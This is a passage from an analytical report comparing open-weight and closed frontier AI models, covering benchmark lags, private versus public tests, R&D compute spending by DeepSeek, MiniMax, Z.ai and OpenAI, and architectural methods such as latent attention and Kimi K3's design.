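| SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
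| GPQA Diamond | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |

PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are CAISI's *held-out* benchmarks, whose questions developers should not have been able to see or train on. In PortBench, the model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles, and is only semi-private because some outside parties may have seen the questions. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of hacking challenges that CAISI has made public.

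SWE-bench Verified barely separates the stronger models, even when their scores differ widely on PortBench, which also tests software engineering. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.6 by only 2 points on SWE-bench Verified but by 18 on PortBench, and nobody takes that as a sign that Anthropic targeted SWE-bench. V4 was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 16 behind on PortBench. DeepSeek aiming at the public test could explain that difference, but so could the narrow spread of scores on that test.

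GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, scored 73 on SWE-bench Verified and 41 on PortBench, almost the same as V4. Either OpenAI targeted the public test about as much as DeepSeek did, or PortBench requires something that both models lack. V4's scores therefore don't show that DeepSeek targeted benchmarks more than a closed laboratory would.

The evidence for selective reporting is stronger. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results, and V4 did worst relative to the US models on tests that DeepSeek's report left out. But other mixes of benchmarks would also be reasonable. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test it ran on V4, counted as much as three mathematics tests together.

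CAISI had found a similar pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, in an evaluation it published in December 2025 using mostly well-known public tests. K2 Thinking scored 89.3 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, just behind GPT-5's 89.8, and beat GPT-5 by 93.1 to 91.8 on a set of competition mathematics problems. But it lost by 56.2 to 63.0 on SWE-bench Verified and by 40.0 to 73.5 on the hacking challenges in Cybench. A follower can thus be far behind on long tasks with tools even when the questions are public.

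CAISI called K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in cyber skills and mathematics. The two models tied on Cybench, which fits that assessment, but K2 Thinking scored nearly 14 points higher on CVE-Bench, the other cyber test.

### Four months or eight?

Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to estimate an average lag of four months, or 8 points, for early 2026. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at three months, or about 7 points.

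The index's statistical model is much like CAISI's, but it also estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability. It can therefore give less weight to tests that barely distinguish between models of similar strength.

The difference between the eight-month and four-month estimates can't all be attributed to benchmark targeting, because the estimates cover different sets of models. CAISI's finding is about one DeepSeek model in April, while Epoch AI averaged over the leading open models of several months. The best open model on Epoch AI's list was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before DeepSeek's V4.

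The measured lag also depends on how models are matched. K2.6 scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Its lag is eight months if it is matched to GPT-5 and five months if it is matched to Gemini 3 Pro. The score is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 148.4 to 159.3 that includes the score of GPT-5.5, a model released three days after K2.6.

Comparing results for a single model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, removes differences in model and date. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), found it level with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, on the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute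 (UK AISI), found it comparable to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, a lag of four months. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

The lag of one model on one date therefore ranges from 3.4 to nearly 7 months, depending on the test. CAISI reports a shorter overall lag for GLM-5.2 than for V4, but the nine benchmarks it ran on GLM-5.2 didn't include ARC-AGI-2. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 was no better than V4 (42 against 44).

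Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs the private benchmark WeirdML, and his colleagues made the most direct comparison of public and private tests in *How far behind are open models* (2026). They used nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, and divided each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of 5 percentage points. For each step, they measured the time between the first closed model passing it and an open model passing it. For example, they recorded a lag of 4.3 months when R1 passed steps that o1-preview had been the first to pass.

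Open models currently lag the frontier by an estimated 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. On both, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Developers of open models may have left some benchmark questions in their data, trained to the test, or both.

The four-month difference between public and private tests doesn't measure targeting alone. All three benchmarks that Ihle and colleagues class as reasoning tests are private, so part of the difference may come from open models being weaker at reasoning. The individual comparisons also depend on judgement, because the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 decide which steps had usable data for both kinds of model and overruled it in several cases.

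The effect of targeting could also be larger than four months. Ihle and colleagues think open models may be further behind in real work than on private tests, because developers train on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain even when the questions are secret. Four months is a sensible first estimate of how much public questions understate open models' lag, but it could be wrong by a couple of months either way.

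### Kimi K3 on Moonshot's tests and on other people's

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some readers concluded that the lag had disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied on rankings from Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his analysis "China has caught up in frontier AI".

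Moonshot's own announcement was more modest, acknowledging that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users would notice the gap. But its table of results made K3 look very close to both models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 35 results and found that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

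Those counts depend on which results Moonshot included. Twenty-four of the 35 results are for vision or agentic work, and five tests appear twice, with and without tools. Moonshot gave no results for hacking, biology, very long documents or advanced mathematics. Five of K3's 12 wins over Fable 5 were by less than one point.

The test settings also varied. Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort throughout, which Mowshowitz says typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or Sol use in similar tests. On several coding tests, Moonshot used its own software to let K3 edit files and run programs, and took other models' scores from public leaderboards. The choice of software made almost no difference on DeepSWE, where it can be checked. K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's software and 67.3 with a standard alternative. K3 also lost to Fable 5 on Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark, so Moonshot evidently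 didn't publish only its wins.

K3's best independent result was in Code Arena: Frontend, where people compare web pages that models have built. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, K3 was the first Chinese model to lead this ranking, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. If the points work like chess ratings, people would prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 57 percent of the time. That is a real advantage in building web pages people like, but it is weak evidence about whether K3 could carry out a long research project.

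K3 beat Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a well-known science test, by 93.5 to 92.6, but it did much worse on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of private mathematics problems. On Tier 4, the hardest part, K3 solved about 39 percent of the problems, while the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90 percent. According to scaling01, K3's FrontierMath results were also behind those of GPT-5.2 Pro, a model then seven months old.

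Overall indexes give different estimates of K3's lag because they weight these skills differently. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the closed frontier. Agentic work and short coding problems make up 58 percent of that index. A preliminary calculation with Epoch AI's method gave K3 a score of 155.5, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Mowshowitz guessed that K3 was six months behind, and at least four.

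The UK and US government institutes then tested K3's hacking skills together. They switched off the US models' system-level safeguards so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
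| ExploitBench, tasks ending in full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| "The Last Ones", steps completed out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

In ExploitBench, a model must turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the US average and GLM-5.2's score of zero on this benchmark. UK AISI had tested GLM-5.2 on "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven.

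ExploitBench is public, so Moonshot could have trained K3 for it. K3's low score suggests that Moonshot didn't, and that a public test inflates a model's score only if its developer trains for it. Another explanation, from The Decoder, is that K3 learned largely from Claude. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of such work. This is plausible, but Moonshot may also have cared less about hacking than about coding and office work.

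K3 also did well on some tests that Moonshot hadn't reported. Mowshowitz notes that it came first on one measure of legal work from the company Harvey and second to Fable 5 in a benchmark of debates between models. These results suggest that K3 wasn't trained merely to pass a chosen list of tests. It seems to be near the frontier at a fairly wide range of tasks and far behind at others, and an average score can easily hide this difference.

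### Are the private tests fair to followers?

Closed laboratories also have reasons to target benchmarks, and some have had better access to the private ones. Ihle and colleagues point out that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and that testing a closed model on ARC-AGI-2 exposes the questions through the company's API, whereas testers can run an open model on their own machines. Either could raise closed models' scores and make the lag look longer than it is. But OpenAI's access can't fully explain why K3 scored lower on FrontierMath, because Anthropic's best models also scored far higher than K3.

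If followers and leaders targeted public tests equally, those tests would still measure the lag between them fairly. The main evidence that followers target them more is that they lag further behind on private tests, but this could have other causes. Ihle and colleagues speculate, reasonably, that closed laboratories care relatively less about benchmark scores because they have more business customers and get more feedback from real use.

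Outsiders also can't check the private tests. A commenter in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* suggested, as an uncharitable reading of the V4 evaluation, that US models do best on tests only the US government can run. The commenter gave PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond as examples, but CAISI describes CTF-Archive-Diamond as public. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI probably had its own political agenda, and noted that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed fairly steady instead of widening.

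As a rough check, a reader of Ihle and colleagues' post compared CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores with the official ones. CAISI gave Opus 4.6 a score of 63 and GPT-5.5 a score of 79, while the official scores were about 69 and 85. The gap is partly due to CAISI averaging the results differently. CAISI evidently wasn't inflating the US models' scores on that test. Readers have to take its PortBench results on trust until it publishes the detailed description it has promised.

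Tests can also understate what an open model can do. UK AISI says its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" open models because it didn't look for the settings that suit them best. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt when testing GLM-5.2 on mathematics because scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Moonshot warns that K3's output can become highly unstable if the software running it doesn't pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it in full.

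Hosting can also introduce errors. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside companies, whose versions sometimes have subtle faults. CAISI instead ran V4 on its own cloud servers and checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond. That check rules out gross mistakes, but it could miss a fault that appears only in long tasks, because GPQA Diamond consists of short science questions.

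Token limits are harder to judge. CAISI allowed each model a weighted total of a million tokens per task on PortBench, which may hold back a model that needs to work longer. That is unfair if the aim is to find out what a model can do without a resource limit, but reasonable if the aim is to compare what models can do with the same resources.

A follower's uneven results can also reflect sensible priorities. Moonshot built K3 for long coding projects and office work, and a customer who wants it for those tasks loses little if it is bad at writing exploits. Its scores mislead only someone who assumes that because K3 does well on those tasks, it can do everything the leader can.

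### Newer open models

Results since September 2026 mostly put open models about half a year behind. In late September, Epoch AI reported a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AI scores on that test had risen from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. In October, Epoch AI reported a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open model.

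GLM-5.3 can nevertheless do serious work outside a benchmark. Epoch AI had it study security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

The security firm Irregular found a similar mixture in K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open model to solve a challenge in the firm's suite of multi-stage attacks, only months after closed models first did. K3 solved none of the harder challenges, which involve looking for new flaws in real software.

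In July, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By late November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the leading Chinese model on the index but was well behind Claude Fable 5.2, with 47 points to 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Tom's Hardware also cites estimates that the lag could reach nine months as the United States restricts access to chips and closed laboratories make distillation harder.

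Part of the change may come from the index itself, which Artificial Analysis had recently revised. Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. That would be expected if followers had aimed at the old tests, but the closed laboratories had also released stronger models in the meantime. Scoring the July versions of K3 and Fable 5 on both editions of the index would separate the two effects, because the models would be the same in both comparisons.

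## What do followers and leaders spend besides the final training run?

AI developers spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs, the runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the split at one leader, OpenAI, and two followers, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu). At all three, final training runs probably took less than a quarter of the money. Followers therefore pay for a good deal of their own research, though far less than the leaders do.

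### What the full bill includes

*R&D compute* is all the computation a company uses to develop models. Besides final training runs, it includes trial runs on small models, failed runs, training models the company never releases, and generating synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for training. The company also has to pay its staff and run its finished models for customers. Running the finished models is called *inference*.

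Hardware costs are easy to count twice. A company that rents chips pays an hourly price, which already includes a share of what the owner paid for chips, buildings and electricity. A company that owns its chips pays most of the cost up front and uses them for years on many projects. An outsider estimating the cost of a training run can count either its chip-hours at a rental price or its share of the owner's costs, but not both.

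Most of the companies discussed here rent their computing hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). MiniMax has no training clusters of its own and calls this a "light-asset" strategy, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, which cites the company's prospectus. The exception is DeepSeek, which mostly runs its own data centres, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek's famous cost figure is therefore based on a rental price that it mostly didn't pay.

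### What DeepSeek's figures cover

DeepSeek multiplied the hours its H800 chips ran by an assumed price of $2 an hour. It published the hours for V3 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and those for R1 in a later version of *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
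| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's SFT examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| *V3 and R1 together* | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The assumed price makes little difference. Denain and Wu price similar chips at $1.50 to $3, which would put V3's cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

The earlier research and ablation experiments that DeepSeek left out matter more. For example, multi-head latent attention compresses what the model has to keep in memory as it reads a long text. Patel and colleagues say it took a team several months to develop. DeepSeek had already used it in V2, the previous model, so the company didn't have to pay for that work again when it built V3. There is no single correct way to divide such a cost among V2, V3 and the later models that use the same method.

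The $10,000 for V3's post-training likewise leaves out the R1-series model that supplied its reasoning examples.

The first version of the R1 paper didn't report compute. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had withheld the number because it would show that the company had more chips than people thought. DeepSeek reported the cost when *Nature* published the paper in September 2025. It was $294,000, about 5 percent of the cost of V3. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips. V3 had used four times as many chips, so DeepSeek's figures don't support the suspicion. The outside estimate of a few million dollars for R1, which circulated during the panic, also looks much too high for the final runs.

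But the $294,000 covers turning V3 into R1, not training V3. A company starting from nothing would have to pay $5.87 million for both. DeepSeek also left out its preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, and its unsuccessful trials of RL on smaller models.

DeepSeek spends more on staff in a year than it spent on training V3 and R1. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek has about 150 employees, and Epoch AI says DeepSeek's junior researchers earn roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year. At an average of $150,000, the payroll would be $22.5 million a year, nearly four times the combined training cost of the two models. The real payroll may be higher, since DeepSeek allegedly offers some candidates more than $1.3 million.

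### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

In January 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. They believed that about 10,000 were H100s and another 10,000 were H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchange data more slowly. The rest were apparently H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, and many of these were still on order. They estimated the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

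These are SemiAnalysis's estimates, and DeepSeek hasn't confirmed them. In the same article, the firm says it is confident only that the hardware cost well over $500 million. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, which uses some of them for trading.

Even if the $1.6 billion estimate is right, it covers servers that V3 used for only a small part of their hours, so people are wrong to quote it as the true cost of V3. Suppose the servers last four years and the $944 million pays for running them over that time. Owning 50,000 chips then costs ($1.6 billion + $0.944 billion) / (50,000 × 4 × 8,760 hours), or about $1.45 per chip-hour. If the chips sit idle 30 percent of the time, each hour of actual use costs about $2.07, which is almost exactly the rent DeepSeek assumed, so its price per hour was reasonable.

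The estimate is more useful for judging how much research DeepSeek could have done. The 20,000 H100s and H800s alone would provide about 175 million chip-hours a year. V3 and R1 used less than 2 percent of that. If DeepSeek used a tenth of the year's chip-hours for experiments, those experiments would have cost $35 million at $2 an hour, about six times as much as the final runs.

A more recent figure suggests that DeepSeek has fewer chips. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said the company had computing resources equivalent to roughly 20,000 H100s and had added much of this in the previous two months. The H100s and H800s in the SemiAnalysis estimate would already have been equivalent to about 20,000 H100s in January 2025. If Liang's figure is right, either that estimate was too high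 or many of the chips belonged to High-Flyer. But the figure comes from a leaked transcript that nobody has verified, and a Chinese company subject to US export controls has reasons to understate how many chips it has.

### What MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed

MiniMax and Z.ai provide much better evidence, because both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their spending. Their prospectuses give R&D compute but don't say how much of it went into final runs. Denain and Wu estimated that part from the size of each released model's training run, using

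cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where peak speed is in operations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips actually reach. For pre-training and SFT, they assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent.

This method can be checked against V3, because DeepSeek reported that pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours. V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, mostly in a low-precision format for which Denain and Wu assume a peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 25 percent utilisation, the formula gives about 2.4 million chip-hours, so the method works well here, though 15 percent would have given 4.0 million and 35 percent 1.7 million.

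| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | R&D compute per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.4 |

Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to models released about a quarter later, because companies spend the money before they release the model. OpenAI's total comes from press reports, and the other two companies' totals come from their prospectuses. All three shares are estimates.

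MiniMax's share is the least certain. Its video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 percent of the estimated cost of MiniMax's final runs, and Denain and Wu could only narrow the model's cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Even at $51 million, final runs would have taken only about half of MiniMax's R&D compute. Excluding the Hailuo models' final runs lowers the share to 12.2 percent, close to Z.ai's, but that figure is too low because the calculation still includes the experiments behind those models.

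Epoch AI's own figures for MiniMax also conflict. Denain and Wu give $141 million for four quarters, while a separate Epoch AI breakdown gives $142 million for the last three alone. If the breakdown is right, the four-quarter total is higher than $141 million, and the share spent on final runs is lower than 22.6 percent.

Z.ai's share is probably too high as well. Its R&D compute figure covers fees to outside computing providers and omits research on hardware the company owns or leases. Including that research would raise the total without changing the estimated cost of the final runs.

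These are shares of spending, and final runs make up a larger share of operations because experiments use chips less efficiently. Researchers wait between runs, and jobs crash. If chips work twice as efficiently in final runs as in the rest of OpenAI's research, final runs, at 9.6 percent of the spending, would account for (2 × 9.6) / (2 × 9.6 + 90.4) = 17.5 percent of the operations. Experiments would still account for far more.

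### Do followers escape the cost of research?

MiniMax's R&D compute cost about $4.40 in total for every dollar it spent on final training runs, and Z.ai's cost about $8.10. Spending beyond the final runs was about $109 million at MiniMax and $189 million at Z.ai. If a follower could simply copy a leader's method and train its model once, its R&D compute would cost about the same as its final run, so both companies clearly still had to pay for research.

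Some of that money may have gone to things other than experiments in the narrow sense, because it also covers synthetic data and unreleased models. Neither company gives a breakdown, but a follower has to pay for these things too.

Followers have to experiment partly because closed labs reveal little. A method may also need adjusting before it works on another company's data and chips. MiniMax also does more than follow, since it develops video models, where OpenAI's language models are of limited help.

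Denain and Wu tested a weaker version of the claim, that followers need *fewer* experiments and can therefore spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of collecting 13 million exchanges with Claude, fits this prediction. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence inconclusive, since it covers only three companies and the margins of error are so wide.

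The same shares give a rough estimate of DeepSeek's total R&D compute spending. If it divided its spending as MiniMax or Z.ai did, the $5.87 million for V3 and R1 would imply a total of $26 million to $48 million. That is far more than the headline figure but far less than the value of its servers. DeepSeek is a different kind of company, so its real total could easily lie outside this range.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

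OpenAI's total for 2024 comes from documents it showed investors that September, which journalists then saw and which include projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI uses press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. OpenAI also recorded $1 billion for research compute, but this was only one year's share of a cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes two years, which would mean that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024, and adds this to the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion for R&D compute. If the cost was spread over three years instead, the total would be $6 billion, and the share for final training runs would fall from 9.6 to 8 percent.

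The estimate for final runs depends mostly on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per H100 per hour, that would cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion would be only 24 percent of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute. Other final runs would add to that, but the total would very probably still be less than half.

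OpenAI's spending rose steeply in 2025. Epoch AI puts its projected R&D compute spending for the year at about $9 billion. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks it probably used more in total to develop GPT-5, including experiments.

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, and that it has committed to spend around $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. This implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. Half of that would be about $8 billion, close to the projected $9 billion. None of these figures comes from a stock exchange filing.

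Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending lists figures from the two prospectuses alongside figures for Anthropic reported by The Information, a technology news site.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | not separated | 48 | 72 |
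| Other costs | 2,900, including staff | 86 | 48 |
| *Total expenses* | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Anthropic's figures are the least reliable in the table. They rest on projections from December 2025 that The Information described as optimistic, and Epoch AI worked out the inference cost from a reported profit margin of 40 percent. Nobody has published enough about Anthropic's final runs to include the company in the comparison of ratios.

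Epoch AI also says that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The table roughly supports this. If the two followers kept spending at the same rate all year, their combined spending on R&D compute and inference was about $625 million. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, about eleven times as much. On R&D compute alone, Anthropic spent only about seven times as much. Part of its lead in spending thus comes from serving many more customers, which isn't part of discovering how to build a model.

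Comparing the cost of a training run with a total budget is a misleading way to judge efficiency, because the two figures can differ greatly even within one company. MiniMax's final runs cost an estimated $32 million over a year, while its expenses came to $314 million in nine months, about ten times as much.

### What similar ratios at different scales show

OpenAI's ratio of R&D compute to final runs is fairly close to Z.ai's, but OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute beyond its final runs, roughly 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. A follower can therefore spend far less on research than a leader and still use most of its R&D compute for research.

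OpenAI also spent more on its final training runs, an estimated $480 million, which is about 18 times as much as Z.ai and 15 times as much as MiniMax. If followers saved money mainly by skipping experiments, the gap in other R&D spending should be much larger than the gap in final runs. It is for MiniMax, since OpenAI spent 41 times as much on other R&D and 15 times as much on final runs, although Hailuo's uncertain cost affects both ratios. For Z.ai, the ratios are 24 and 18, and the difference is too small to mean much given the errors in the estimates.

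The similar ratios suggest that the compute used in a final run is a poor estimate of total R&D compute at any scale, and that multiplying it by four to ten gives a better one. But the multiplier describes a company's whole output over a year, so it may not hold for a single model. V3, for example, inherited methods from V2, while another model might have needed years of preparation.

These figures don't show that a capability *requires* that many experiments. A company with spare chips will keep experimenting as long as it expects the results to be worth the cost, so the ratio partly reflects its budget and ambitions. The figures also don't show that followers and leaders do the same kind of research. For every dollar spent on final runs, Z.ai could spend $7 getting known methods to work and OpenAI could spend $9 looking for new ones, and their accounts would look similar. Readers could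 tell these kinds of research apart with a log of which experiments tested methods that a leader had already demonstrated, but no company has published one.

Mansfield found that imitation costs vary widely in other industries too, so a single multiplier for all AI companies would be surprising. Denain and Wu hope that stock market listings by OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, will provide more data. A prospectus would show a leader's total spending, which is now known only from press reports. It might still omit the cost of final training runs, as the MiniMax and Z.ai prospectuses did. Denain and Wu could estimate that cost for MiniMax and Z.ai because both companies publish most of their models, which closed laboratories don't do.

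## Which parts of a follower's recipe would a leader also need?

Outsiders can sort the parts of a follower's recipe by asking whether each choice would still make sense for a laboratory with no stronger model to learn from and no known target to aim at. If it would, that part solves a problem leaders also have, and the follower's account of it is evidence about the frontier. Spending figures don't allow this sorting because they combine research that repeats a leader's work with research that is new.

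A leader would also need many parts of a follower's recipe, because both train similar networks on similar chips and both run short of memory. For example, an attention layer that saves memory does so whether or not another company has a better model.

| Part of the recipe | Does it make sense without a leader? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | Yes | The gain may change with scale |
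| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting weights | Yes | Same |
| RL algorithm | Yes | Results depend on the base model |
| Training software | Mostly | Some of it works around particular chips |
| Choosing and cleaning data | Mostly | Another company's model may do the cleaning |
| Tasks modelled on a benchmark | Partly | Somebody first had to decide what to test |
| Examples from a stronger model | No | A leader has no stronger model |

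A part that passes this test still needs evidence that it works, ideally from comparing two models that differ only in that part. Even if it works, a leader may not need it, because the leader may have solved the same problem in another way.

### Latent attention

When a model generates text, its attention layers compare each new token with the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token. The key helps determine how relevant the token is, and the value holds the content to pass on. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the text and takes up memory that could be used to serve other customers.

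DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), introduced with its V2 model in 2024, compresses each token's keys and values into one short list of numbers. It stores only that list and a small separate key for the token's position.

Each layer of V3 has 128 attention heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. Ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer, while MLA stores 512 + 64 = 576. At two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens would need about 400 gigabytes across V3's 61 layers with ordinary attention, or five times the 80 gigabytes of memory on one of DeepSeek's H800 chips. With MLA, the same text would need about 7 gigabytes.

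That comparison overstates MLA's advantage, because many developers already let heads share keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. MLA stores 576, which is 72 percent fewer.

In its V2 paper, DeepSeek also tested whether the compression made models worse, comparing MLA with ordinary attention at two sizes. In models of about 16 billion parameters, MLA cut the cache to 14 percent of the size ordinary attention needed, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 48.7 to 50.0. In models of about 250 billion, the cache fell to 4 percent and the score rose from 57.5 to 59.0. These are DeepSeek's own measurements, but other developers have adopted the method. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from South Korea's sovereign AI project, gives the smaller cache as the reason for using MLA. A leader with far more customers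 has at least as much use for the saved memory.

R1's RL algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also saves memory. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward an attempt will earn, then compares the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO doesn't need the second network because it compares each reward with the average for a group of attempts, as in the earlier example with 16 attempts. The evidence that GRPO gives better results is weaker. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but after tuning it did nearly as well.

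### Kimi K3's attention and residual design

MLA makes each token's entry smaller, but the cache still grows with every token. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Moonshot uses in most of K3's attention layers, keeps a memory of fixed size. For each new token, the layer looks up the token's key in the memory, compares the result with the new value, and adds a fraction of the difference, set by a writing strength. If the memory returns 3, the new value is 5 and the writing strength is 0.5, the memory then returns 4 for that key. Old content also fades, at a separate rate for each row of the memory.

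A memory of fixed size can't keep everything, so some of K3's layers still read the whole text. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which cites the released model's settings, 69 of K3's 93 attention layers use KDA and 24 use MLA. Only the MLA layers need a growing cache, so the cache is about 74 percent smaller than if all 93 layers used MLA.

Moonshot had tested nearly the same pattern on a model with 48 billion parameters, a fifty-eighth of K3's total. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this model beat one using only MLA on every task evaluated when both were trained with the same recipe. It also produced text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context.

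K3's second change concerns how information passes from layer to layer. In a standard network, every layer adds its output to a running total, so layer l receives

h(l) = v₀ + v₁ + … + vₗ₋₁

where v₀ represents the token at the start and the other terms are the outputs of earlier layers. The total keeps growing, and each layer's share of it shrinks. After 90 outputs of similar size, each is roughly a ninetieth of the sum. Moonshot's *Attention Residuals* (2026) replaces the sum with a weighted average,

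h(l) = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

whose weights add up to 1 and depend on the content. A layer can therefore take 40 percent of its input from one useful earlier layer. Keeping every output available is expensive when a model is spread over many chips, so K3 uses a version that adds up outputs within blocks of layers and then weights the blocks. Moonshot found that about eight blocks kept most of the benefit.

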